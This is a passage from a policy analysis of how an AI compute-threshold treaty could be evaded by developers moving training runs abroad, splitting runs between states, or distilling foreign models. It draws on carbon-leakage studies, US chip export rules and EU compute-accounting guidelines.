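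Känzig and colleagues also report that, among companies with worldwide emissions data, total emissions did not change significantly as European carbon prices rose. This is only weak evidence that nearly all the emissions saved in Europe reappeared elsewhere, because a real change in the total could have gone undetected. The companies also supply these data themselves, in a survey that Känzig and colleagues consider open to underreporting.

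Two Chinese studies that they summarise show production moving even less far. When China tried out emissions trading in some regions, emissions rose at unregulated firms that shared an owner with regulated ones. Under a separate energy rule for large manufacturers, regulated firms cut their output and shifted some of it to unregulated firms in the same conglomerate, but did not become more energy-efficient. In both cases production stayed within one country and one corporate group, where moving it is about as cheap as it can be.

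### Climate laws in 98 countries

Eskander and Fankhauser studied leakage at the national level, covering 1,056 climate laws passed in 98 countries. They used consumption-based accounting, which counts the carbon in everything a country consumes, and subtracted the carbon the country emits to get its net carbon imports. If climate laws push dirty production abroad while people go on buying the same goods, net carbon imports should rise.

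Eskander and Fankhauser found no significant effect in the first three years after a law passed. After that, each additional law reduced net carbon imports slightly, by 0.07 to 0.22% relative to GDP. Leakage was therefore, if anything, negative, although when the two income groups were analysed separately, the effect was significant only in high-income countries. Eskander and Fankhauser had not expected this and say the causes need more research. They suspect that technology and policies spread across borders and that this takes time.

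The study's breadth is also its weakness, because a subsidy for solar panels and an economy-wide carbon tax each count as one law, and most of the laws probably gave no factory a reason to leave. The study is good evidence that ordinary climate legislation has not driven most industry out of the countries that passed it, but much weaker evidence about what a single, very costly duty would do.

### Why models predict more than researchers observe

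The most obvious explanation is that the policies were mild. Känzig and colleagues estimate that even in 2019, after allowances had become more expensive, Germany's effective carbon price was €10.81 per tonne, compared with €54.54 in Sweden, after accounting for emissions that no carbon price covered. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues limit their conclusion to "modest differences in carbon prices".

Europe also tried to limit leakage by giving companies free allowances. At first it gave away most allowances, and after auctions became the main method in 2013, it continued to give generous free allocations to sectors on the official list of those at risk of leakage. The recession after the 2008 crisis also left many companies with more allowances than they needed. Researchers measured leakage with these precautions in place, and it might well have been higher without them.

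Many of the early studies stop around 2014, only six years after the European cap began to bind, and industrial plants last much longer than that. Companies had time to move production that could move easily, but a company that would choose to build its next plant elsewhere might not have faced that choice yet.

Another reason is that countries chose whether to commit. Those that expected to lose a lot of industry had good reason to stay out, as the United States did, or to ask for an easy target. Kyoto allowed Spain to increase its emissions by 15% while Germany had to cut its own by 21%. A formula that imposed heavy duties on a reluctant country would probably cause more leakage than has been seen from willing countries with negotiated targets.

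Finally, most studies of outcomes leave out the fuel market. Aichele and Felbermayr study only trade, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues study only movements within companies, and Eskander and Fankhauser deliberately exclude what foreigners consume. A lower world oil price reaches every country at once, so its effect is very hard to detect by comparing countries, but models can include it. Part of the gap therefore arises because the models and the observations cover different effects, and low observed rates are not evidence that leakage through the fuel market is small.

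### What raises and lowers leakage

The conditions behind the leakage rates above can be applied to other activities, though the rates themselves cannot simply be transferred. The first condition is the cost of the duty relative to the cost of leaving. A carbon price of €10 was a small burden for most factories, and few of them moved. The same charge could drive out a business with thin margins, while a very profitable one might ignore a much larger charge.

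The cost of leaving depends mainly on what an operator has to abandon and what it already has at the destination. Heavy plant is expensive to abandon, which fits the German finding that firms with little capital moved most readily. Leaving is cheaper for a company that already has a second site. The Chinese conglomerates, for example, only had to send the work to a sister company. Leakage should therefore be highest for activities that need few fixed assets, or whose operators can rent or already own suitable assets abroad.

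Leakage also depends on whether goods made abroad can be sold in the regulated market. A steelmaker can escape Europe's carbon price by producing elsewhere and still sell to its European customers. More leakage is likely when buyers can easily switch to foreign products, which is why the EU has started charging for the carbon in some imports. An activity whose results cross borders at almost no cost is fully exposed to this kind of leakage unless the regulated market restricts imports.

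Wider coverage can both reduce and increase leakage. When more countries have similar duties, there are fewer places to move to, and the expectation that others will soon follow may be enough to discourage a move. But Eskander and Fankhauser point out that as most countries tighten their policies, the gap between them and the remaining few grows, which may increase leakage to those few. A large group of regulated countries also has more effect on the world price of the inputs the activity uses, so when the group uses less of them, they become cheaper for everyone outside it.

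Leakage also depends on the destination. Känzig and colleagues found that emissions rose most where the rules were weakest. The destination's capacity limits leakage, at least for a time. If unregulated countries have only a few suitable plants, most of the activity can't move there until someone builds more.

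## Moving training to lightly regulated states

In the three-state example, developer X's main run of 4×10^26 FLOP makes up most of the training in state A. If X moves that run to state B, the totals change as follows.

| State | Total if X trains in A | Total if X trains in B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5×10^26 FLOP | 1×10^26 FLOP |
| B, lightly regulated | 0.5×10^26 FLOP | 4.5×10^26 FLOP |
| C | 0.8×10^26 FLOP | 0.8×10^26 FLOP |
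| All three | 6.3×10^26 FLOP | 6.3×10^26 FLOP |

If B belongs to the treaty, its new total puts it in the heavy tier the following year. By then A has dropped into the light tier, so X can do its next main run in A. A year later A is heavy again and B is light, and X goes back to B. By alternating between the two states, X never has to do a main run under heavy duties, although one of the states always has them. If B is outside the treaty, X can stay there.

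Relocation is a serious problem for the treaty only if heavy duties burden a developer enough to make moving worthwhile, the developer is able to move, and a suitable host state has light duties or none. There is good evidence that developers can train abroad, but hardly any on how they would respond to safety duties.

### What heavy duties would cost

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) cites a Reuters report from May 2023 in which OpenAI's chief executive warned that the company might leave the EU if its regulations were too burdensome. The EU adopted the AI Act anyway. The threat is only limited evidence that companies would move training, because OpenAI is an American company and leaving the EU would mainly have meant giving up European customers. X could train in B without losing customers, since it could still sell the finished model in A.

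Abiri thinks the fear of regulation is mistaken. He argues that investment flows towards regulated markets, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and unclear liability keeps companies from acting. He may be right about many rules, but he notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental policy. That research therefore adds little to the evidence from carbon leakage, and it doesn't show how a developer would react to a licence for a single enormous training run.

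An H100 running at half its rated speed performs about 5×10^14 FLOP per second, so X would need about 63,000 of them to finish its main run in 21 weeks. At the price Scher and colleagues used, those chips cost about $2 billion. If inspectors and safety tests added $10 million (an invented figure), X's costs would barely change.

An approval process that delayed the training run by three months would leave $2 billion worth of chips idle, or at least push them into less valuable work, while competitors carried on. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". A developer that believed this would pay a great deal to avoid a three-month wait.

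A cap on training compute gives developers the strongest motive to move. If A's duties included a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run, X could not do its main run there. Inspection and reporting probably wouldn't drive developers away, slow licensing might, and a cap that applies in A but not in B almost certainly would.

### Moving a company and moving a run

A frontier company probably could not leave the United States against the government's wishes. It would need an export licence to ship its chips abroad, which the government can refuse. The president can also use emergency economic powers to freeze assets and block transactions with foreign parties. The company could not move hundreds of researchers and tens of thousands of chips in secret. If it defied the government, it would lose its American banks, investors, cloud providers and supply of new chips.

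A company that left the United States would also struggle to find enough computing power elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly as much as all Chinese companies together rent overseas. ChinaTalk expects data centres in the United States to have 56 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, and no small country could offer anything comparable.

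All this makes X unlikely to emigrate, but under a territorial attribution rule it doesn't need to. X can keep its headquarters, staff and investors in A and train over the internet on chips in B. Its run needs about 63,000 H100-equivalents, around a twentieth of what Anthropic was using. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, those chips draw about 63 megawatts, within the range of a single large data centre.

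Suitable places already exist. ChinaTalk, using data from the research group Epoch AI, counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. That is enough for eleven runs like X's at once. But a run ten times as large would need 630,000 H100-equivalents for the same 21 weeks, so the margin would disappear if training runs kept growing. X would also have to find chips that nobody else had rented, and it would have to trust a foreign operator with a model that rivals would want to steal.

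US export law does little to stop an American company from moving its training abroad. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries, but Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as they file monthly reports. The rule also removed a control on exporting the parameters of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government had never enforced that control.

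A's government could tighten the law, and it would have strong reason to do so if X tried to move abroad. It has much less reason to object when X moves only a training run, because X still pays taxes in A, the finished model returns to A, and A drops into the light tier. A government that disliked its treaty duties might even encourage the move.

### Chinese developers in South-East Asia

Chinese companies have already shown that a developer can train its models abroad without relocating. In the early 2020s, as the United States tightened controls on AI chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of those chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to an ambiguity in an American rule of October 2023. The rule banned exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it left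 unclear whether that covered a foreign data centre that kept the chips and rented them out. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent them, so demand shifted from China to nearby countries.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, of which 1 million, or about 22%, are rented in foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The total also includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports and smuggled chips. For 2027, the institute forecasts 2.8 million rented out of 8.8 million, or about 32%.

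ChinaTalk also puts the rented share at roughly a fifth for November 2026, although its figures imply a total nearer 6 million. Rented chips matter more for the largest models, because they sit in much bigger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. ChinaTalk puts the rented share at a third when it counts only computing power that can train the most advanced models.

Neither share is precise. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated the share at more than a third of all China's computing power. The estimate fell to a fifth because of a new model, while the Johor and Batam sites kept growing. ChinaTalk's April article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, concludes that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless it can look into cloud providers' operations.

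The figures also measure chips rather than training, and a rented chip may be used to answer users' questions instead. The best evidence of training is an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, summarised by ChinaTalk. He found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those developers could get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them, so at least some of the models were probably trained abroad, but his method can't distinguish rented chips from smuggled ones.

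These companies went abroad to get chips, not to escape safety duties, and the episode is not evidence that a safety duty would have made them leave. The export controls took away most of what the companies needed to train at home, so the controls worked more like a strict cap than an inspection. The episode does show that a developer with a strong enough reason can use large clusters in another country without moving its staff or headquarters, and that a host country can build those clusters within a few years.

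A territorial metric, which counts chips where they are located, can badly misplace activity. Three data centres in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The metric would count that capacity as Malaysia's, although Malaysia develops none of the models, and China's figure would be lower by the same amount.

### The American rule of November 2026

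The United States responded by regulating remote access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, released the rule on 16 November 2026, although WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) dates the release to 15 November. Global News reported that the rule took effect immediately, but Holland & Knight, writing after its publication, say it took effect on 19 November.

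Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. A company counts as based in one of these places if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed, and ChinaTalk equates this with about 760 H100s. Running at half their maximum speed, 760 H100s perform about 1.2×10^25 FLOP in a year. A Chinese developer could therefore stay below the limit and still train a model that exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the training would take about a year.

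The rule also covers indirect access through intermediaries, and it adds together data centres that share workloads. It applies to chips installed earlier as well. If a foreign data centre starts renting existing chips to a Chinese company, that change of use needs authorisation, and data centres that already have such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days. If a data centre won't answer questions about who its customers are, that counts as a warning sign, and the exporter must resolve it before shipping anything.

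If BIS enforces all this, it will affect many chips. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule's wording covers nearly all of the visible rented clusters that Chinese companies use for frontier work. In its model, each additional tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule actually stops delays the growth of China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The rule would therefore have to stop about half of the rented computing power to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up to nine months, but that figure is for models and is the combined result of export controls, China's immature chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

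The rule could stop much less than half. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video on a social network. The operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If BIS accepted that those chips are used only to recommend videos, the rule would not cover a large part of the rented capacity. Companies could also get around the rule through intermediaries. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips and is suspected of passing some of them to China.

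As written, the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could respond by renting chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

The rule's legal basis is also open to dispute. BIS now says that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. But WilmerHale point out that BIS had earlier advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill to extend those rules. The operator of a data centre in Johor could reasonably argue that it had followed official guidance.

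Enforcement depends on politics too. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a path between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement is more likely than either. The effects reported so far are therefore early. In early November, before BIS released the rule, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials expressed concern.

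The first American export controls were based on where the chips were, and the activity moved to places the controls didn't cover. About three years after the October 2023 rule, the United States began to base controls on who was using the chips. A treaty with a territorial metric would start with the same gap that American export policy had in the early 2020s.

### Would the host states stay outside?

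Relocation also requires a government willing to host the training run with few conditions. Data centres bring investment, and a country with little AI industry of its own loses nothing by staying out of a treaty aimed at frontier developers. Several such countries could compete to host X's run, as European states once competed for technology companies.

Malaysia's behaviour suggests that host countries will tolerate only so much evasion. In November 2026 its trade ministry announced that it welcomed investment in data centres but "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", and the government was investigating whether companies had re-exported chips. Singapore had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations. Both governments had reason to cooperate because their data centres run on American chips. According to Stan, the Commerce Department will watch for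 countries that tolerate evasion, and it could respond by restricting imports, adding licence requirements or blacklisting the companies involved.

That pressure could also work for a treaty if members agreed not to supply chips to non-members. Hardly any state could host a frontier run without chips that depend on American technology. China is the obvious alternative supplier, but Epoch AI estimates, according to ServerNews, that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia ships.

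The United States would have to do most of the enforcing, and it would also have the heaviest duties under the treaty. It pressed Malaysia in order to slow down a rival, but under the treaty it would have to press a host state to stop an American developer from reducing America's own obligations. Other members might suspect, with some justification, that it would not try very hard. China's foreign ministry already describes the November rule as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", so China would probably not accept American export controls as a neutral way to enforce a treaty.

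### Training runs compared with factories

Most of the conditions that raise carbon leakage also apply to AI training, some to an extreme degree. A cement company that leaves Germany has to abandon its kiln, whereas X can rent chips in B and sell or rent out the ones it has in A. The cement company also has to ship its product back, while X can send a finished model across the border as a file. One training run accounts for most of A's total, so a single decision can move 80% of the country's measured activity, which relocating a single factory is unlikely to do.

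The low leakage rates measured when Europe's carbon prices were low are reasonable grounds for optimism about inspection duties, which may cost X less, relative to its profits, than a carbon price of €10 cost a steelmaker. A cap would cost X far more, so those rates are very weak evidence of how much leakage a cap would cause.

The main condition in the treaty's favour is that an unregulated country can't host a frontier run without a very large cluster, and outsiders can often see one being built. But this limit on capacity is temporary. ChinaTalk cites a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis, made before the November rule, that the largest Chinese cloud companies would double their overseas leasing to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029. That would still be small next to American capacity, but more than sixty times what X's run needs.

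### When one state buys fewer chips

Training can also leak without any developer moving, because when A's developers buy fewer chips, chips become cheaper for everyone else. This effect may be stronger than the similar one in fuel markets, since factories can't quickly change how many advanced chips they make.

The size of the effect depends on how buyers and manufacturers respond to a lower price. Suppose A's developers buy 40,000 fewer chips in a year. The price then falls until other buyers' extra purchases and manufacturers' cuts in production add up to 40,000. If each 1% fall in price leads other buyers to take 3,000 more chips and manufacturers to make 1,000 fewer, the price falls by 10%. Other buyers take 30,000 of the chips, and manufacturers never make the remaining 10,000. The leakage rate, measured in chips, is 75%. In general:

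leakage rate = extra purchases by others ÷ (extra purchases by others + cuts in production)

When chip supply is fixed, every chip that A forgoes goes to another buyer, so the leakage rate is 100%. Over several years the rate should fall, since manufacturers who expect weaker demand will build fewer factories.

Chip supply appears tight enough for this to matter. In a January 2026 rule on selling certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026), the US government required exporters to show that the sales would not divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. This condition makes sense only if Chinese and American buyers compete for the same production. The Institute for Progress argues that Huawei's output will fall well short of Chinese demand even at its peak, so American chips would add to China's computing power instead of replacing Chinese ones. Demand is also strong outside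 China. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for their own data centres in South-East Asia, though BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

Export controls change who gets the chips. If A is the United States, the chips its developers forgo can't simply go to China, but they can go to Europe, the Gulf, or any other buyer with a licence. The January rule creates some leakage in the opposite direction. It limits shipments of each covered chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers take 800,000 of a given chip instead of 1 million, the limit falls from 500,000 to 400,000. Where exporters are already selling up to the limit, China gets one fewer chip for every two that Americans forgo.

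A leakage rate measured in chips may still overstate the leakage of dangerous training. The world's frontier training falls if a hospital group in Europe buys the chips to run existing models, but not if a developer in B adds them to a large cluster.

When X moves its main run to B, the owner of the chips it leaves behind in A will want to rent them out again in the same market, and some of the new tenants may be other developers. If those developers use the chips for 1×10^26 FLOP of training, A's total falls by only 3×10^26, while B's still rises by 4×10^26. The leakage rate is then 133%, and more training happens worldwide than would have without the duty.

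## Splitting a training run between states

X can train the same model as before and keep both A and B out of the heavy tier by splitting its main run equally between a data centre in A and one in B. A then reports 3×10^26 FLOP, which is its half of the run plus 1×10^26 of other training, and B reports 2.5×10^26. Both totals are below the threshold of 3.5×10^26.

The run doesn't have to be split equally. A and B both stay out of the heavy tier as long as A hosts between 25% and 62.5% of the run and B hosts the rest. X could do a larger run by also using C. The three states can host a total of 10.5×10^26 FLOP without any of them exceeding the threshold, and their other training uses 2.3×10^26. That leaves room for a run of 8.2×10^26 FLOP, about twice the size of X's current one, and all three states would keep their light duties.

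The world total doesn't have this weakness, because it is 6.3×10^26 FLOP however X divides the run. But a national metric is meant to show which states should have heavier duties, and the world total can't be used to determine that.

Splitting can also backfire. If the threshold were 2×10^26 FLOP, an undivided run would put only A in the heavy tier, but equal halves would put both A and B there, and X would face two sets of inspectors. Splitting helps X only if the whole run would push one state over the threshold and the divided run would keep every state below it.

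### What counts as one run

The treaty has to define a training run before it can treat the two halves as one. When *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) appeared, there was no standard method for deciding which activities to count, and the possible definitions give quite different figures.

Suppose X's 4×10^26 FLOP consists of 2.4×10^26 for pre-training and 1.6×10^26 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. X also used 0.6×10^26 FLOP to generate synthetic data, meaning training material written by another of its models. The example treaty doesn't count that. (All these figures are invented.)

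The narrowest definition of a run is one continuous job on one group of chips. Under this definition, X's largest run is its pre-training, at 2.4×10^26 FLOP. A data centre's operator can easily measure a job, but the job's size depends on how the developer organises the work. If X's pre-training stops for repairs in week ten and restarts a few days later, it counts as two runs.

A run could instead include all work on one set of weights (the model's parameters). X's run is then 4×10^26 FLOP, regardless of pauses. The widest definition covers all the compute that went into the released model, including what was used to generate synthetic data, and gives 4.6×10^26 FLOP. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* leans toward this definition, since its first principle is to count everything a project spent. The widest definition leaves a developer the least compute to separate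 from the run, but somebody has to decide which experiments contributed to the finished model.

The definition also affects any cap on individual runs. Under a cap of 3×10^26 FLOP, X's project is legal if a run means a job but illegal if it means all work on one set of weights.

### Division by place and by stage

X can divide its run by place, with several sites training the model at the same time and regularly combining their results. It can also divide the run by stage, pre-training the model in A and then sending it to B for reinforcement learning. Dividing by stage is simpler because the sites don't need to stay in constant contact. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) also describes the work after pre-training as particularly well suited to dispersed sites.

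The table shows each state's total, in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| State | Whole run in A | Half in A, half in B | Pre-training in A, reinforcement learning in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 3.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All three | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| States with heavy duties | A | none | none |

If X generates the synthetic data in C, C's total stays at 0.8×10^26 because the treaty ignores such data. Counting it would raise C to 1.4×10^26, still far below the threshold. (Data from a foreign company's model would raise the separate problem of distillation.)

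Splitting the run by stage takes A out of the heavy tier only if the later stages use a lot of compute. X has to move 1.5×10^26 FLOP out of A, more than a third of the run. If X's reinforcement learning added 14% to pre-training compute, as fine-tuning did in Heim and Koessler's largest case, moving it to B would remove only about 0.5×10^26 FLOP, and A would stay in the heavy tier at 4.5×10^26.

Even a small training stage can affect risk because it can add a great deal of capability. State A might inspect pre-training thoroughly while the model acquires its most dangerous abilities in State B, where regulatory duties are light.

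### The European rule on cumulative compute

The EU already counts training compute by model rather than by training job. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer should add up the training compute that counts towards the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the same company, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, even after release.

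A developer can calculate the compute by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they reached. Location doesn't appear in the formula. If X uses 31,500 H100s in A and 31,500 in B for 21 weeks, at half their maximum speed, it has to report about 4×10^26 FLOP, just as it would for 63,000 chips in one place.

The compute used to generate the synthetic data counts too, including samples that X threw away, so the cumulative total is 4.6×10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the EU threshold. X may leave out compute for safety tests, failed experiments and auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. It may also leave out compute for generating publicly accessible synthetic data, so publishing the data would lower its total by 0.6×10^26 FLOP. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only the compute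 that directly updates the weights.

The developer must estimate the model's training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise it must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. A developer that pre-trains a model with 0.8×10^25 FLOP and adds 0.3×10^25 a year later therefore has to notify the Commission at the second stage. The example treaty counts by calendar year, so the two stages would count towards different totals even if both took place in A.

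The guidelines accept estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. This margin matters most near the threshold, where a reported 0.8×10^25 FLOP could be as much as 1.04×10^25.

These guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's late-July summary, still describes training compute as the test for whether a model is general-purpose, with an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

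The EU can ignore where the chips are because it regulates the company that puts the model on its market, wherever that company is based. A treaty could do the same for duties attached to a run, such as a cap or a licence, so that X couldn't escape them by splitting the work. But this wouldn't fix the national threshold. Even if X's model is known to have taken 4.6×10^26 FLOP, A and B are both below the threshold again if each is assigned only the part it hosted. To prevent this, the treaty would have to assign the whole run to one state or to every state that hosted part of it.

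### When another company does the next stage

The European rule is looser when an unrelated company modifies the model. Suppose X releases its model after pre-training, when the cumulative total is 3×10^26 FLOP including the synthetic data. Z, a company in B that is independent of X, then adds the reinforcement learning.

Z takes on the duties of a provider only if it changes the model significantly. The guidelines' indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, here 1×10^26 FLOP. If Z used 1.6×10^26 FLOP, it would be a provider, and the guidelines would presume that its model poses systemic risk. If Z used 0.9×10^26 FLOP, it would normally have no such duties, although that is nine times the systemic-risk threshold for a new model.

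The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit, because most developers can adapt existing models without taking on a provider's duties. The threshold is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. But this also means that modifications of the largest models can use the most compute without reaching the threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 instead set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning a covered model. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, that threshold was 3×10^25 FLOP, provided the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. Z's 0.9×10^26 FLOP would have been three times that.

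If Z can't find out or estimate how much compute X used, the limit under the guidelines is instead a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. That is a thirtieth of the limit Z would have if X published its figure, so X's secrecy would increase the burden on Z.

X can't avoid the rule by hiring Z, because work on X's behalf counts as X's own. There could still be disputes about whether Z is really independent. The guidelines suggest looking at who controls the weights, among other things. A national total avoids this problem, since Z's training counts towards B's total whoever ordered it. The relationship between X and Z matters only for duties that depend on the size of the run.

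### Ordinary reasons to use several sites

Developers may split a training run because one site can't get enough electricity, so a split run isn't proof of evasion. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest training runs needed well over 100 megawatts, and cited projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much electricity to one site. Kryś and colleagues also report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, although neither company has published the distances between its sites.

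Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from autumn 2024, gives the example of a developer that needs 10 gigawatts of power and finds it easier to get 2 gigawatts in each of five places. Large companies would also like to combine the data centres they already have, and universities with a few hundred chips each could pool them for a project that none could manage alone.

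X can't easily use this excuse, because its run fits into one large data centre. The excuse would be much more plausible for a run ten times larger. These reasons also favour several sites more than several countries, since a developer in a large country can often find a second site at home. Even so, enforcing a treaty that penalised only runs split to avoid duties would mean establishing why the developer chose each site. Counting by model avoids this, because the total is the same whatever the motive.

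Some projects have no single developer. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates distant sites, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute computing power and nobody is in charge. They knew of no fully decentralised project in 2025, though several start-ups were working towards one. The European Commission would usually treat the coordinator of a consortium as the provider. If a project had no coordinator, those enforcing a treaty would have to track many small contributions across many states, with no company to ask for the total.

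Hyperdimensional concludes that compute thresholds won't last. Its main example is a proposed rule that would make data centres check the identity of customers who use more than a certain amount of compute. If the threshold applies to each facility, a developer can stay below it by using more facilities. As in the three-state example, the weakness comes from applying the threshold to a place. A threshold that applies to a model can still work if someone can find all the parts of the training run and add up their compute.

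### Finding the parts

Under the example treaty, X has no need to hide a split run, because splitting is lawful and each state reports its own part. If the treaty required the parts to be added together, X would have a reason to make them look unrelated.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare splitting a training run with financial crime. Someone who wants to hide a large sum from the authorities may break it into several bank deposits, each too small for the bank to report. One bank may see nothing unusual, but investigators who can see all the deposits may recognise the pattern. "Compute structuring", as Seferis and Fist call it, works similarly when each cloud provider sees only part of a training run.

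They think regulators could probably detect a split run. They estimate that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training. These companies already check their customers' identities and record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves in and out. If providers reported large jobs to a central body, it could add up each customer's work across providers. Stages run one after another add up to the same total as an uninterrupted run. Parts that run at the same time have to exchange data, which gives the central body a reason to look at them together.

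The method would flag some innocent work. Seferis and Fist accept this because so few companies can afford frontier training that inspecting a few extra jobs would be a small burden. Evasion would still be possible, but they would count the method as a success if hiding a training run stretched it from the typical 100 days or so to three years or more, because the model would be out of date by then.

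It is still uncertain how well a frontier model can be trained across distant sites, and Seferis and Fist say that progress in such training could weaken their method.

The assumption about a handful of providers may fail first. The data centres in Johor grew within a few years, and new operators there would have to join the reporting system. A developer that owns its data centres has no separate cloud provider to report on it, so the central body would need inspections or chip registers instead.

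Kryś and colleagues are less confident. They agree that detection would be difficult without information sharing, and say that work on identity checks and monitoring is too slow to deal with the risk, though they don't know how likely developers are to try to split runs this way. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says that if developers learned to train dangerous models across clusters that are each small enough to be permitted, governments could lower the permitted size. They would then have to track many more clusters, and do so more intrusively.

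The main obstacle is political, because countries would have to share their records. A's regulator can require every data centre in A to report, but those records cover only 2×10^26 FLOP of X's run, and the rest is in B. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate, and the records could reveal what a country's leading companies, or even its armed forces, are doing.

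They suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers, which would reduce the problem. The central body might need only an identifier, the amount of compute, the dates and some indication of links with other jobs. But A and B would have to use the same identifier for X, or nobody could match the two halves. Cloud providers could also share records voluntarily before there is a treaty, though those with more to hide would be less likely to take part.

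The American export rule of November 2026 already adds sites together, and it can do so abroad because foreign data centres need American chips. A treaty body would have that leverage only if its members gave it some. Neither A nor B would be eager to, because matching the records could put A back in the heavy tier, and B might lose X's business.

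## Distilling foreign models

X's run takes 4×10^26 FLOP wherever the chips are. Distillation lets another developer get some of the benefit of that run without repeating it. If Y, the developer in state C, trains its own model on answers from X's model, part of the computation behind Y's model took place in A and counts only toward A's total.

### How one model learns from another

The developer starts with its own model, the student, and a large set of prompts. It sends the prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and collects the answers. It checks the answers, for example by running the code or checking the arithmetic, and throws out the bad ones. It then trains the student on the rest until the student gives similar answers.

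In a report carried by NDTV in November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found a small example of distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

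The classic form of distillation uses more than the text of the answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The student learns to copy these probabilities. At each position in the text, training tries to reduce

loss = − Σ p_T(v) × log p_S(v)

where the sum covers every token v, p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for that token, and p_S(v) is the student's. Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, so that unlikely tokens count for more.

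Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 3%. If the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%, the loss is 0.76 (with natural logarithms). The loss is lowest, at 0.39, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

A customer of a commercial model usually gets only the text, here the word "Canberra". The loss is then −log p_S(Canberra), or 0.69, and the student learns nothing about how the teacher rated Sydney. If the teacher picks tokens at random according to its probabilities, the two losses are equal on average, so the student is still trained toward the same target. But Sydney appears in only one answer in fourteen, so the student needs many answers to learn what it could have learned from a single set of probabilities.

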